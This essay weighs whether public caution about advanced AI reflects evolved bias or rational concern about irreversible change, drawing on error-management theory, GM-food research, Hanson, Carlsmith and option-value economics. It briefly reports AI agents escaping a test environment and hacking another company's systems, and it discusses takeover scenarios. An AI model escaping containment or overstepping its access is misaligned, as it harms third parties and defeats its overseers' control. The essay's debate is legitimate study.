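# Is public caution about advanced AI an evolved bias or sound judgement?

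## What the dispute is about

In September 2026, 64 per cent of American adults told pollsters that artificial intelligence (AI) is developing too fast, as Labow (2026) reported for the AP-NORC polling centre in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Writers disagree about whether this view is justified. Some attribute it to a fear of change that people inherited from ancestors who lived among predators and hostile strangers, and consider that fear misplaced when applied to AI. Others think people are right to be cautious about a step they may be unable to reverse. The dispute is mostly about advanced AI, meaning systems at or beyond the current frontier, including systems that could outperform people at most intellectual work.

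Governments and companies are deciding how much weight to give public caution about advanced AI. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had called for a more moderate pace of development, and that the Trump administration had rejected a slowdown.

The polls alone cannot show whether public caution about advanced AI is an evolved bias or sound judgement. A respondent who says "too fast" may be thinking of her job, her children's schooling or machines that escape human control, and she may have an argument or only a feeling.

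### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that people fear AI because evolution made them fearful is usually making three claims. The causal claim is that people are cautious about AI because of psychology they inherited. The reliability claim is that their caution is therefore poor evidence of danger. The policy claim is that governments should therefore discount it. A psychologist could settle the causal claim while knowing very little about AI, but settling the reliability claim requires comparing people's caution with the actual danger. The policy claim also depends on what governments owe to public opinion.

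Fear of heights shows that the causal claim can be true when the reliability and policy claims are false. *Irrational AI-nxiety* (Quillette, 2017), written by a psychologist, compares fear of AI to a visitor's fear on the glass catwalk over the Grand Canyon. Her palms sweat although she is completely safe, because human minds evolved in a world without glass floors. If the same visitor stands on the rim where there is no glass or railing, her palms sweat for the same inherited reason, so the causal claim is still true. But the reliability claim is now false, because a fall would kill her and her fear is good evidence of that danger. The policy claim is also false, because a park warden would be foolish to refuse to put up a fence on the ground that fear of heights is only an instinct.

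The visitor's psychology is the same on the catwalk and at the open edge, so somebody has to inspect the floor to tell the two apart. The Quillette psychologist does try to examine AI itself, arguing that intelligence does not automatically bring aggression and that engineers will choose the temperament of their machines much as breeders chose the temperament of dogs. The strength of these arguments does not depend on whether people inherit any fears.

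The causal claim alone does not establish the reliability claim, so defenders of the reliability claim usually add an appeal to evolutionary mismatch, in which a trait that helped our ancestors does harm in changed surroundings. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, give the example of a sweet tooth. It helped people who were short of calories, and it harms people who have plenty of sugar. We can call the sweet tooth a mismatch because we know both what sugar did for our ancestors and what it does to us. To say the same of caution about AI, we would already have to know that AI is less dangerous than it feels, which is the point in dispute.

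The step from the reliability claim to the policy claim also has gaps. Even if the public's unease is poor evidence, there may be better evidence for the same conclusion. An open quarrel in the autumn of 2026 was partly about this. The blogger Scott Alexander accused the psychologist Steven Pinker of telling the public, or promoting others who did, that people like Alexander fear AI only because they are male, or that their unconventional lives make them untrustworthy. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, rejected the accusation and insisted that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person, but still called most of the doom scenarios preposterous.

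Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered with an argument that does not rely on anyone's feelings. He wrote that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been more intelligent than the last, and that nobody has a compelling reason to expect the improvement to stop just short of the human level, so AI will pass it at some point. Concluding that AI is dangerous takes further steps, but a critic can examine each one without asking why Alexander was inclined to believe it. If those steps are sound, a government has reasons for caution that do not depend on voters' instincts.

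A government might also listen to the public for reasons other than the accuracy of the public's judgement. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly, independent of both the leading AI companies and national governments, to govern how fast the technology moves. Someone who thinks ordinary people are poor judges of technical risk could still support her proposal, on the ground that those who bear a risk should have a say in it. One can also reach the policy claim without appealing to psychology. In remarks that Hendrix quotes, President Trump justified pressing on by saying that the United States leads China and that he wants to keep it that way.

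### Bias, and why caution is not the same thing

Bias here means error that consistently leans in one direction, as when a bathroom scale reads two kilograms heavy every morning. A scale that reads slightly high on some days and slightly low on others is only imprecise. Calling someone's caution a bias therefore means saying that it is systematically wrong, which requires some standard of what would have been right.

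A cautious disposition alone does not meet that description. If a walker finds a soaking ten times as bad as carrying an umbrella, she is right to carry one whenever the chance of rain is above one in ten, even though she will often come home dry without having needed it. A neighbour with less to lose from a soaking would wait for a higher chance of rain, and he might think her timid if he counted only the dry days. She is making a mistake only if she overestimates the chance of rain, for example by putting it at one in two when it is one in twenty, or if she gives the soaking more weight than she herself thinks it deserves.

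We can check the walker's estimates of rain against weather records, but we have no comparable record for machines that outperform people at most intellectual work. People who suspect a bias must therefore look for indirect signs, such as preferences that change for no relevant reason.

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. They describe a survey of Californian electricity customers that seems to show it. One group of customers had a much more reliable supply than the other, and the researchers asked both groups to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose what they already had, and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the group with the unreliable supply, 58.3 per cent chose to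 keep their service, and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one. It would be a strange coincidence if most people in both groups already had the service that suited them. Bostrom and Ord admit that any single study of this sort has other possible explanations, but they add that further experiments have excluded many of them.

Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, is probably one source of status quo bias. Most changes bring some losses and some gains, so a person who overweights the losses will turn down changes that would leave her better off. Wording alone can trigger loss aversion. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that Bostrom and Ord retell, subjects chose a response to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the experimenters said the safe programme would save 200 of them, 72 per cent preferred it to a gamble.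 When they described the same outcome as 400 deaths, only 22 per cent did.

Neophobia is the avoidance of things because they are new. A rat shows it when it leaves an unfamiliar food alone, and so does a child who will not try a vegetable she has never seen. Neophobia differs from status quo bias, though the two are easily confused. The Californians who kept their poor electricity supply showed status quo bias, but they were hardly afraid of the unknown, because they already knew what a reliable supply was like.

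An irreversible change is one that people cannot undo, or can undo only with far more effort or money than it took to make. A town that repaints its medieval church can paint it back next year, but if it demolishes the church, it can at best build a copy. Unlike the other terms, "irreversible" describes the change rather than the mind of the person considering it. Defenders of caution therefore cite irreversibility as a reason to go slowly, since a reason can be good whatever the temperament of the person who gives it.

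Even a preference for what one already has may involve no error. In another experiment that Bostrom and Ord discuss, researchers randomly gave students either a decorated mug or a bar of Swiss chocolate, then offered everyone a swap. If the students had chosen by taste alone, about half should have traded, but some 90 per cent kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord do not treat this as a clear case of status quo bias, because the students may have become attached to their mugs, and attachment is not a mistaken belief. They make a similar allowance for the United States' reluctance to adopt the metric system. Few people doubt that metric units are better, but the cost of switching might still exceed the benefit.

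### Conservatism with a small c

Small-c conservatism is a disposition to keep existing arrangements unless there is good reason to change them. It is distinct from support for any political party. A person with this disposition puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the change, but she need not believe that whatever exists is best. She may apply this standard to a coastline, a language or a public health service as readily as to a monarchy.

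Wanting to be cautious about AI is different from being politically conservative. In a poll reported by Fox News, Democrats, liberals and voters under 30 were more likely to favour a slower pace of AI development than Republicans, conservatives and voters aged 65 and above, although majorities in every group urged care. Researchers who link conservatism to sensitivity to threat mostly study political conservatives, and they define conservatism partly as opposition to equality. Their findings may therefore not hold for a young liberal who wants AI companies to slow down.

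### Who holds which view

The economist Robin Hanson is the best-known defender of the view that caution about AI is an evolved bias. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson (2023) attributes part of the worry to "simply fear of change". He returned to the theme in "Don't Other AIs", a post on his blog, *Overcoming Bias* (Hanson, 2026). The Quillette psychologist shares this view but concedes that concern about new technology is often sensible. Michael Shermer, a veteran critic of conspiracy theories, also thinks the caution is an evolved bias. *AI Apocalypse Redux* (Shermer, 2026) traces apocalyptic thinking to ancestors who lost little by fleeing from the wind in the grass but could die if they ignored a predator.

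These writers agree less than they appear to, because each proposes a different cause. Hanson points to a fear of change and of those who are different, the Quillette psychologist to a fear of unfamiliar minds, and Shermer to a tendency to see hidden agents behind random events. Evidence for one of these causes may not support the other two.

A second group regards caution as the rational response to irreversible change. It includes many writers on AI safety and economists who work on option value, which is what one gains by keeping a choice open until more is known. Their reasons differ too. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, that the expected outcome of building superintelligent AI with anything like present methods is human extinction. Anyone who believes that doesn't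 need option value to justify caution, because the expected harm is reason enough. An economist may think disaster unlikely and still prefer to wait, because she expects to learn more and could not correct a mistake afterwards. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith responds more directly to Hanson's charge. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* (2024), he grants that worry about AI is a fear of an uncontrolled other, but asks whether that is always the bad sort of fear.

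People who want to conserve existing practices and values can draw on an older literature. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman, defended inherited institutions against the French revolutionaries. Michael Oakeshott, a twentieth-century English philosopher, described conservatism as the disposition of people who enjoy what they have. G. A. Cohen, a socialist throughout his career, held that valuable things which already exist deserve a loyalty that we don't owe to better replacements before they exist. None of them wrote about advanced AI, so anyone who uses their arguments has to work out how they apply to it.

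### Where they part

Hanson and Shermer both rely on the factual claim that human beings have an evolved aversion to new technology, or at least to something that AI resembles. If they do, the philosophical question is whether an evolved origin discredits a judgement, or whether people can be right about AI for much the same reason that the visitor is right about the open edge of the canyon.

Both sides also appeal to history, which might supply some of the track record that AI lacks. They disagree about how earlier warnings turned out, and about how to weigh a false alarm (acting against a danger that doesn't exist) against a missed alarm (failing to act against one that does). They also disagree about how much harm waiting would do. A slower pace postpones cures as well as accidents, so someone who accepts everything the economists say about irreversibility may still think the delay does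 too much harm. Surveys bear on the narrower question of whether opinion about AI changes with the wording of the question, as a bias might, or with what people learn about the technology.

Cohen's conservatism raises a disagreement that none of this evidence can resolve. Hanson and the AI safety writers mostly argue about how the future will turn out. Cohen would also ask what people owe to the valuable things they already have, even when a replacement would be better.

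## The case that caution is an evolved bias

Natural selection favours animals that survive and breed, and an animal can do both even if it is wrong most of the time. Psychologists have used this to explain many human fears, and writers such as Shermer have applied the explanation to AI. Others who call caution a bias attribute it to intuitions about what is natural and clean, to suspicion of strangers, or to a dislike of change that people feel once they can picture the change. Some of these explanations are much better supported than others.

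### Alarms that are usually false

An animal hears a noise in the grass that may be a lion. If it flees, it loses an amount F in energy and feeding time, whether or not there is a lion. If it stays, it loses nothing when the noise is only the wind, and a much larger amount M when the noise is a lion. If the probability of a lion is p, the average loss from staying is pM. Fleeing is the better choice when pM exceeds F, which happens when p exceeds F/M.

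Suppose F is 1 and M is 100, so the threshold is 1 in 100. If the animal hears a hundred noises that each have a 2 in 100 chance of being a lion, it loses 100 by fleeing every time and about 200 by always staying. It should flee every time, even though about 98 of the noises won't be lions. Right at the threshold, 99 in 100 alarms are false, but no animal with the same hearing could do better by following a different rule.

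In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) reaches the same threshold by assuming that fleeing uses 100 calories and that a lion does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off at burnt toast because they want one that never misses a fire. Nesse writes that 99 per cent of the animal's responses will be false alarms, but this is true only of noises right at the threshold. A roar is much more likely to come from a lion, so a smaller share of flights from roars are false alarms.

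Haselton and Nettle (2006) apply this reasoning to many human biases in *The Paranoid Optimist*. According to their theory, error management, selection favours whichever kind of mistake did our ancestors less harm, even if they made it more often. In one of their examples, sticks are nine times as common as snakes, and overlooking a snake is 50 times as harmful as retreating needlessly. The best-adapted animal then retreats even when the evidence fits a stick more than five times better than a snake.

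Haselton and Nettle find the expected pattern in many places. People overestimate how fast a sound is approaching, which gives them time to get out of the way. A single bout of sickness can put someone off a food for years. In one experiment, people watched a researcher fill two containers from the same box of sugar but still preferred the one labelled "table sugar" to the one labelled "NOT sodium cyanide". Johnson and colleagues (2013) go further and describe error management as a general feature of life.

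An evolved tendency towards alarm makes modern people too cautious only if the relative harms of missed dangers and false alarms have changed since it evolved. Suppose a woman becomes alarmed at a 1 in 100 chance of danger, because missing a danger (M) was once a hundred times as harmful as a false alarm (F). If the danger she now faces would be only five times as harmful as avoiding it, she should wait for a 1 in 5 chance. Until someone corrects her, she will run from many things she should ignore. AEI, a Washington think tank, raises this kind of evolutionary mismatch in an essay suggesting that worry may help us less amid modern security and abundance than it did when danger was everywhere.

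Shermer gives a recent example of a false alarm. In November 2026, Microsoft, several large banks, the US aviation authority and the National Security Agency all had outages within days of one another, and some people suspected an out-of-control AI. Shermer traces the outages to separate, mundane causes, including a software bug and a router upgrade. He attributes the suspicion to the habit that led our ancestors to mistake the sound of the wind for a predator.

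But a well-adjusted alarm also produces false alarms, so a list of them cannot show that people are too easily alarmed. Showing that requires the current values of F and M, and nobody can look up M for advanced AI. Shermer himself writes that regress can happen in "one colossal calamity", and if AI could cause one, M is very large and a low threshold is correct. ProSocial World's *Making the right mistakes* recommends error management as an aid to decisions about climate change and weapons of mass destruction, where some mistakes also do far more harm than others.

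Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to suppress a cough. Nesse points out that they can often block the body's defences safely, because those defences tend to overreact, but that suppressing a cough too much after surgery may lead to pneumonia. Knowing that most coughs are excessive is therefore not enough for a doctor to decide how to treat a particular patient.

Error management can also be misread as a theory about what people believe. McKay and Efferson rightly separate biased behaviour from biased belief. Haselton and Nettle blur this distinction by counting an animal as believing something whenever it acts as if it were true. But an animal that flees at a 1 in 100 chance of a lion need not believe that a lion is there. Similarly, a voter who wants AI to slow down because she sees a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe still expects things to turn out fine, and she may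 have the probability exactly right.

Haselton and Nettle's account raises a further difficulty, because they think selection made people paranoid about some things and optimistic about others. They expect people to overestimate their control over events in situations where trying and failing did our ancestors little harm but passivity did them a lot. The founder of an AI company may have inherited his confidence that he can control his systems, just as a voter may have inherited her worry about them.

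Inherited fears are also specific to certain threats. In experiments that Haselton and Nettle review, people overestimated how often electric shocks accompanied pictures of snakes and spiders, but not pictures of damaged electrical outlets, which can give a shock. People also come to fear snakes on less evidence than they need to fear guns or cars. If AI is more like a car than a snake, our inherited fears may respond to it too weakly. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) suggests that this happens with medical falsehoods, because people evolved to judge the reliability of human speakers and may not be as guarded against text from a machine. A column in Psychology Today describes people as "blind in both directions", unable to see either what matters or what is coming.

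A purely evolutionary explanation also cannot easily explain the timing of public fear. *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* (Paul, 2026) reports that AI took two of the top ten places in the twelfth annual Chapman University survey of American fears. An inherited disposition may explain why people respond to AI with fear, but it would not change from one year to the next, so something else, perhaps the news or AI itself, must explain why the fear has grown.

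### Nature, essences and contamination

The best-developed evolutionary explanation for opposition to a technology concerns genetically modified (GM) food. In *Fatal attraction*, Blancke, Van Breusegem and colleagues (2015) ask why so many people oppose GM crops when research has found that growing them poses no specific risk to health or the environment. They argue that most people have neither the time nor the wish to learn how genetic engineering works, so people rely on intuitions that evolved for other purposes, and remember and repeat the claims that best fit those intuitions.

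One such intuition is that every living thing has a hidden, unchanging core that makes it what it is. This was useful to our ancestors, because anyone who recognised a tiger already knew it had claws. But the intuition misleads people when they think of DNA as the core. In an American survey, more than half of respondents did not reject the idea that a tomato with catfish DNA would taste of fish. People also tend to see purpose in nature and to feel that nobody should meddle with its order, which may be why critics accuse plant scientists of "playing god" even in secular parts of Europe.

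Disgust can be explained in the same way as flight from a lion. Refusing a wholesome meal does less harm than eating a poisonous one, so disgust is easily triggered. For example, people find orange juice revolting after an experimenter has stirred it with a sterilised cockroach. Blancke and colleagues note that people object more to GM food than to other uses of genetic modification, as one would expect if disgust contributed to their objections.

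Their most telling evidence of bias is that people object to GM crops for reasons they don't think important elsewhere. Opponents say that GM crops are unnatural and that multinationals profit from them. Both complaints apply equally well to medical biotechnology, yet people think they matter only for GM organisms. *The role of genetic essentialism and genetics knowledge in support for eugenics* (2021) later offered some support for the role of essences, reporting that people who think of genes as essences are more afraid of GM food. This correlation doesn't establish whether the intuition causes the fear.

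The biologist Ivan Couée thought this account was unfair to the public. In *Hidden Attraction* (2016), he argues that Europeans watched industry spread thousands of chemicals while ignoring the effects, then watched scientists document the damage, and only afterwards saw governments tighten the rules. Citizens who remember this have reason to doubt early assurances about any new technology, and Couée calls their doubt "empirical rationality". In *The Need to Understand GMO Opposition* (2016), Blancke, Van Breusegem and colleagues accept that such memories may have made people more careful, but reply that the memories do not explain why people single out GM crops. They add that opposing all GM organisms is still unreasonable given the scientific evidence.

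Couée's explanation applies to AI more easily than theirs does. A person who has lived through broken assurances about chemicals can apply the lesson to software, but AI is not a food and does not belong to a species. Researchers can extend the disgust account to almost anything. For example, *The Challenge of the Yuck Factor in Public Acceptance* (2025) predicts disgust at engineered living materials, which incorporate living organisms, but concedes that nobody has yet studied people's reactions to them in depth.

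The bigger difference from AI is that Blancke and colleagues had evidence of the safety of GM products before they looked for a bias. They say they are not calling public worries irrational in general, and they want people to judge each GM product by its results rather than by how it was made.

### Strangers and machines

Other people may have been the greatest danger our ancestors faced. Overlooking a hostile stranger could be fatal, while wrongly suspecting a harmless one usually did little damage. Suspecting a member of one's own group was riskier, because it could start a fight within the group. Haselton and Nettle therefore expect people to see threats most readily in outsiders. They cite experiments in which darkness made people more inclined to associate other ethnic groups with violence but had little effect on stereotypes about laziness or ignorance, a pattern that looks more like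 a defence against attack than general dislike.

People also see minds where there are none. When they watch moving circles and squares, they find it hard not to see chasing and escaping. Someone with both tendencies might see a language model as a stranger with plans.

The 2017 Quillette essay used this idea to explain fear of AI. Its author argued that before there were courts and police, even an abandoned campsite was a reason to be wary, and signs of greater ability were more frightening. Twenty sets of tracks were worse than one, and a sophisticated weapon was worse than a fishing pole. A machine cleverer than any human should therefore frighten us most. To show that this wariness extends beyond humans, she pointed to fictional aliens, who are given a human desire for conquest, and to ghosts, who keep their memories after death but become psychopaths for no clear reason.

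The essay is now dated. It described human-like AI as unlikely in the next few decades. Six years later Hanson, who also argued that the fears were overblown, wrote that the best AIs already seemed to pass the Turing test, meaning people mostly could not tell them from a human in conversation. A machine can also do damage without being aggressive. Page (2026), in *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology*, describes how agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Page concludes that the risk of misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what its designers intended, is "already at our door".

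The idea behind the essay is still popular. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) presents stories of machines that want to survive and seize resources as more revealing about us than about language models. The earlier essay's comparison of AI with domesticated animals also has a newer defender, Maarten Boudry. In the abstract of a talk, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, he responds to Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who believes that competition between companies already subjects AI systems to a form of natural selection. Boudry thinks domestication is the better analogy. The two disagree about what AI systems will be like, so neither argument depends on a theory of human fear.

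Lim, Yong and Tan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Fundamental Motives, and Evolutionary Mismatch*, review studies in which people who felt endangered copied others, kept to the status quo and took fewer risks. People frightened by AI might therefore become more resistant to change on unrelated matters too. But Lim and colleagues also think AI can bring real dangers, including stress, fraud and political unrest, even though it can help people pursue some of their evolved goals, such as finding a mate or gaining status.

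### Robophobia

Better evidence that people misjudge machines comes from research that has little to do with evolution. *Robophobia* (Woods, 2022), by a law professor at the University of Arizona, collects much of it and defines robophobia as a bias against robots, algorithms and other nonhuman deciders. Patients prefer a human diagnosis to a computer's even when they know the computer is more effective. In experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, people trusted an algorithm until they saw it make a mistake, and then had less confidence in it than in a human, even if they knew it was more accurate. We can fairly call this a bias because we can check people's judgement against accuracy figures.

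Woods considers several causes, including fear of the unknown, fear of losing control, disgust at robots that look almost human, and overconfidence in human ability. Fear of the unknown fits the public's early suspicion of refrigerators and tractors, but not Dietvorst's finding that people trusted the algorithm less as they got to know it. Woods also reports the opposite bias. In some experiments people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than a person's, and people who work with automated systems can become complacent about them. He accepts that there are also good reasons for wariness, such as harms that fall mainly on disadvantaged groups and the power a successful algorithm gives its owner.

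Woods suggests asking how the machine compares with the human it would replace. If self-driving cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, keeping them off the road means accepting more deaths. This comparison is sensible for cars, bail decisions and diagnoses, where researchers can count the errors of both humans and machines. It helps less with a system more capable than any human, which has no record of errors to compare. Woods also likens the fear of losing control over machines to the fear of flying, which therapists treat by reminding passengers that they chose to board. But most people can't choose whether a company builds advanced AI.

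### Hanson's argument about change

Hanson thinks people mainly fear change itself. His 2023 argument begins with his four decades among futurists and their audiences. Most people, he says, are vaguely optimistic about the future but become deeply uncomfortable when somebody describes a distant future in plausible detail. If they believed such a future was coming, they might well want regulation to prevent it. They usually reassure themselves that it is all science fiction, but ChatGPT has made that harder.

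Hanson then argues that the future would have been alien to us even without AI. Human culture is very malleable, and over the past 100,000 years it has changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold within the next century or so. If he is right, our descendants will soon have values very different from ours, and some of them will be more powerful than us within our lifetimes. Hanson says our descendants will be "unaligned" in the same sense as the machines AI researchers worry about, whose goals conflict with what people want.

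Next Hanson compares this future with the AI disaster that people fear most, in which a single system rapidly improves itself, takes over and kills everyone. The main differences he sees are that in the AI disaster the successors are machines instead of flesh and blood, the change is much faster, and one system causes it instead of a whole society. He doubts that the material matters much and finds the speed implausible, but he concedes that a lone AI would be less likely to respect the property of the humans it displaced. Otherwise, he thinks, people are afraid that beings with other values will inherit the world, which was going to happen anyway.

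Finally, Hanson believes that if people had understood past changes in advance, they would have voted against most of them, much as he thinks they did with nuclear power. In his view, progress has therefore depended partly on ignorance. He sees danger when voters can foresee a change, because they may stop it, and then the next, until progress ends.

A Quillette article that Human Progress republished in 2025 suggests that voters might favour regulation in particular because of how our ancestors dealt with food shortages. They rarely solved a shortage by inventing something. They rationed, shared and punished hoarders, and the article argues that people today instinctively prefer restraint to invention as a result. Its subject is climate change, where inventions such as nuclear power and carbon capture offer an alternative to restraint. With AI, the invention is the source of the worry, and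 a person who favours a technical solution may want a slowdown to give researchers time to find one.

Hanson's first step rests on his own impressions of audiences, and his last can't be tested because nobody can rerun history. Even if both steps are correct, the voters he imagines might not have been mistaken, because they might have correctly foreseen that their descendants would abandon what they cared about. Those changes also shaped us, which may be why we are inclined to call them good.

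A more obvious weakness of the comparison with human descendants is that everyone dies in the AI disaster. Our great-grandchildren, whatever their opinions, will need breathable air, drinkable water and farmland, so they cannot ruin these for us without ruining them for themselves, whereas a machine needs none of them. Human children also usually grow up among the people they will replace and become attached to them. Hanson noticed that most people who answered him trusted human descendants more than AI, but he complained that they could hardly explain why. He asked how sure they were that humans in a fast-changing culture would spare their elders. He says only that one can hope older people will be able to retire peacefully on their investments, and that this is far from assured.

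### Is it wrong to fear AI for being different?

In Quillette, Hanson also criticised fear of AI on moral grounds, calling it "othering", the old habit of marking out a group for suspicion, exclusion or domination. He wrote that in recent centuries people have usually done better by trading with their enemies than by trying to isolate them. He also gave reasons to expect AIs to behave well. Their makers are liable for the harm they do and therefore test them, and companies will design them to fit into roles that humans now fill. Hanson also argued that humans mostly obey the law because they fear punishment and disapproval, and that these could restrain AIs whether or not AIs have morals.

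In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith reconstructs the charge that fearing AIs more than future humans is favouritism towards one's own kind. On this view, people fear AIs more because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments or create a worthless future, but neither AIs nor their values will in fact be any worse in these respects. Carlsmith replies that the argument depends entirely on this last claim. If Bob differs from other people in that he likes to murder, they are right to be afraid when he gains power. The people most worried about AI are also generally willing to care about the welfare of a digital mind that can feel, so their worry is not simply prejudice against metal minds.

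Carlsmith thinks Hanson's grounds for the second claim are weak. A machine that companies have trained to do a job in a human economy may still not care about what humans care about. Laws restrain people partly because no group of citizens can overpower everyone else, so they might not restrain AIs that held most of the hard power. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson by arguing that clever people could in principle band together against everyone else but don't, because they have no common cause, and that AIs may not have one either. That would make a joint takeover less likely, though a second commenter objected that this assumes many of the AIs are already reliably on our side.

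Carlsmith takes Hanson's point about human descendants more seriously, but draws the opposite conclusion. If our descendants' values would drift until the future was worthless by our standards, we would have a reason to try to influence their values as well as the machines'. Hanson asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks did not fix our values. We are, but Carlsmith points out that almost anyone is glad of the process that gave them their values, including beings who wanted to maximise suffering. He prefers to ask whether the Greeks would have approved of the change in values after thinking it over. Aristotle defended slavery, but perhaps we could have persuaded him that he was wrong, in which case the change was an improvement by his own standards. Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with the change. Still, Carlsmith is somewhat uncomfortable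 with controlling what later generations will value, and he thinks people who want to control the values of AIs should be too.

### An evolutionary psychologist on the other side

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, wrote a book about how sexual choice shaped human nature and is among the fiercest critics of the AI companies. In a 2025 interview with Shapira, *Top professor condemns AGI development*, he called rushing into superintelligence "absolutely foolish and reckless and frankly evil". His example shows that a person can accept that evolution shaped the human mind without dismissing the fear of AI as an evolved bias, though one professor's alarm is weak evidence that AI is dangerous.

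Miller also draws on human nature to describe what people could lose. In *Professor Geoffrey Miller, Part II*, he told Keller that mass unemployment would cause a mass loss of self-esteem, meaning, and sexual and social attraction within relationships, and would make the disruptions of the late 1960s look trivial. If people evolved to want the respect of others and to win partners partly by earning it, they will still want respect and partners after machines take over the work.

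## The case that caution about irreversible change is rational

Unlike an animal that hears a noise in the grass and must run or stay at once, people deciding about a new technology can often wait and learn more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this choice for development that can destroy irreplaceable parts of the natural environment. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. They found that when a step is irreversible and people will learn more about it later, waiting is sometimes best even if acting now has a positive expected value. This holds even for a decision-maker who has no fear of change or aversion to risk.

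### Why it can pay to turn down a good bet

Suppose a step brings a gain of 1 at once. Later it turns out either well, bringing a further 10, or badly, bringing a loss of 30. The chance that it turns out well is 0.8, and nobody can undo it. On average, acting now yields

1 + (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 30) = 3.

If the decision-maker had to choose today between acting and never acting, she should act. But if she can wait until she knows how the step would turn out, she should wait. She gives up the immediate gain of 1, but she then acts only if the news is good, which yields 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average.

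If she could undo the step without loss, she would have no reason to wait. She could act now and reverse the step if she got bad news, for an expected value of 1 + (0.8 × 10) = 9. She would also have no reason to wait if she learned nothing by waiting, because she would face the same odds later, worth 8 − 6 = 2, and would have lost the immediate gain. The case for waiting therefore requires both irreversibility and learning, and people disagree about whether both conditions hold for advanced AI.

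These sums weigh a loss of 30 exactly three times as heavily as a gain of 10, so neither risk aversion nor loss aversion affects the answer. A computer program that maximised average profit would also wait. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula for option value, which is the average result of choosing after the facts are known, minus the result of making that later choice using only today's averages. In the example it is 8 − 2 = 6. It can never be negative, because a person who receives information is free to ignore it. Fisher remarks that leaving out option value may seem irrational, but that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had done so.

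The advantage of waiting is 8 − 3 = 5, which is less than the option value of 6 because waiting also sacrifices the immediate gain of 1. Fisher and Hanemann wrote *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) partly to correct an economist who had confused the two. The distinction matters because the advantage of waiting can be negative. If the immediate gain were 7 instead of 1, acting now would yield 9 and waiting would still yield 8, so she should act, even though the step is irreversible and she could have learned more by waiting. This is consistent with Arrow and Fisher, who treated irreversibility as reducing a project's benefits, which one then compares with the costs as usual.

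In this example, acting now is better only if the immediate gain exceeds the average loss that waiting would avoid, which is 0.2 × 30 = 6. The size of the later gain doesn't affect this choice. If it were 1,000 instead of 10, acting now would yield 795 and waiting would yield 800. Enormous promised benefits are therefore no reason to hurry if waiting doesn't reduce them. But if waiting loses even 1 per cent of the later gain, it yields only 792, and she should act now. Much of the disagreement about slowing AI is over how much of the benefit a delay would destroy.

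Businesses face the same problem when they build factories. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the theory in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). Suppose a factory costs 80 and makes one widget a year for ever. Widgets sell for 10 today, and from next year they will sell for either 15 or 5, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the expected sales are worth 110 today, so building now makes an expected profit of 30. But a firm that waits a year can choose to build only if the price rises, and waiting is worth about 39 in today's money. Dixit and Pindyck compare the firm's position to holding a call option, a contract that lets its holder buy a share later at a fixed price without having to. Building the factory uses up the option, so a careful firm counts the option's value as part of the cost of building. Fisher shows that their model and the environmental one have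 the same mathematical form.

Few real decisions are as clear-cut as these. People can often undo a step at some loss, and what they learn by waiting is often unreliable. In the first example, if she could undo the step at a loss of less than 5, acting now would be better than waiting. If waiting only lets her run a test that is wrong one time in four, waiting yields 4.5, still more than the 3 from acting now. If the test is wrong four times in ten, waiting yields only 2.4, and she should act now. A person who recommends delay should be able to say roughly how much would be lost by reversing the step and how reliable the new information is likely to be.

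### When waiting doesn't help

Sometimes people can learn about a step only by taking it. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill to find out whether there is enough to sell. They accept that the argument for waiting does not apply to such cases, but think they are less common than critics suppose. Uncertainty about what development will destroy usually calls for research instead, such as studying the medicinal properties of local plants, which biologists can do before anybody clears the forest. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, uses the release of GM organisms to show how the case for waiting can disappear when only an irreversible commitment brings new information.

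Even then, a small trial may be enough. Suppose the decision-maker in the first example can take the step at a tenth of its full size and complete it only if the trial goes well. She gains 0.1 at once, then has a 0.8 chance of gaining the full 10 and a 0.2 chance of losing 3, for an average of 7.5. That is nearly as good as waiting for free information and much better than taking the full step at once. Fisher and Hanemann therefore ask how much development it takes to learn anything useful. If critics are right that we can only learn about a technology by building it, that is a reason to build some of it, but perhaps not very much.

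Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, discusses the common argument that governments should put off climate policy until the science improves. Governments cannot recover the money they spend by acting now, but they also cannot reverse any warming that happens while they wait. Anyone who argues from irreversibility has to consider both losses, and it may not be obvious which choice keeps more options open.

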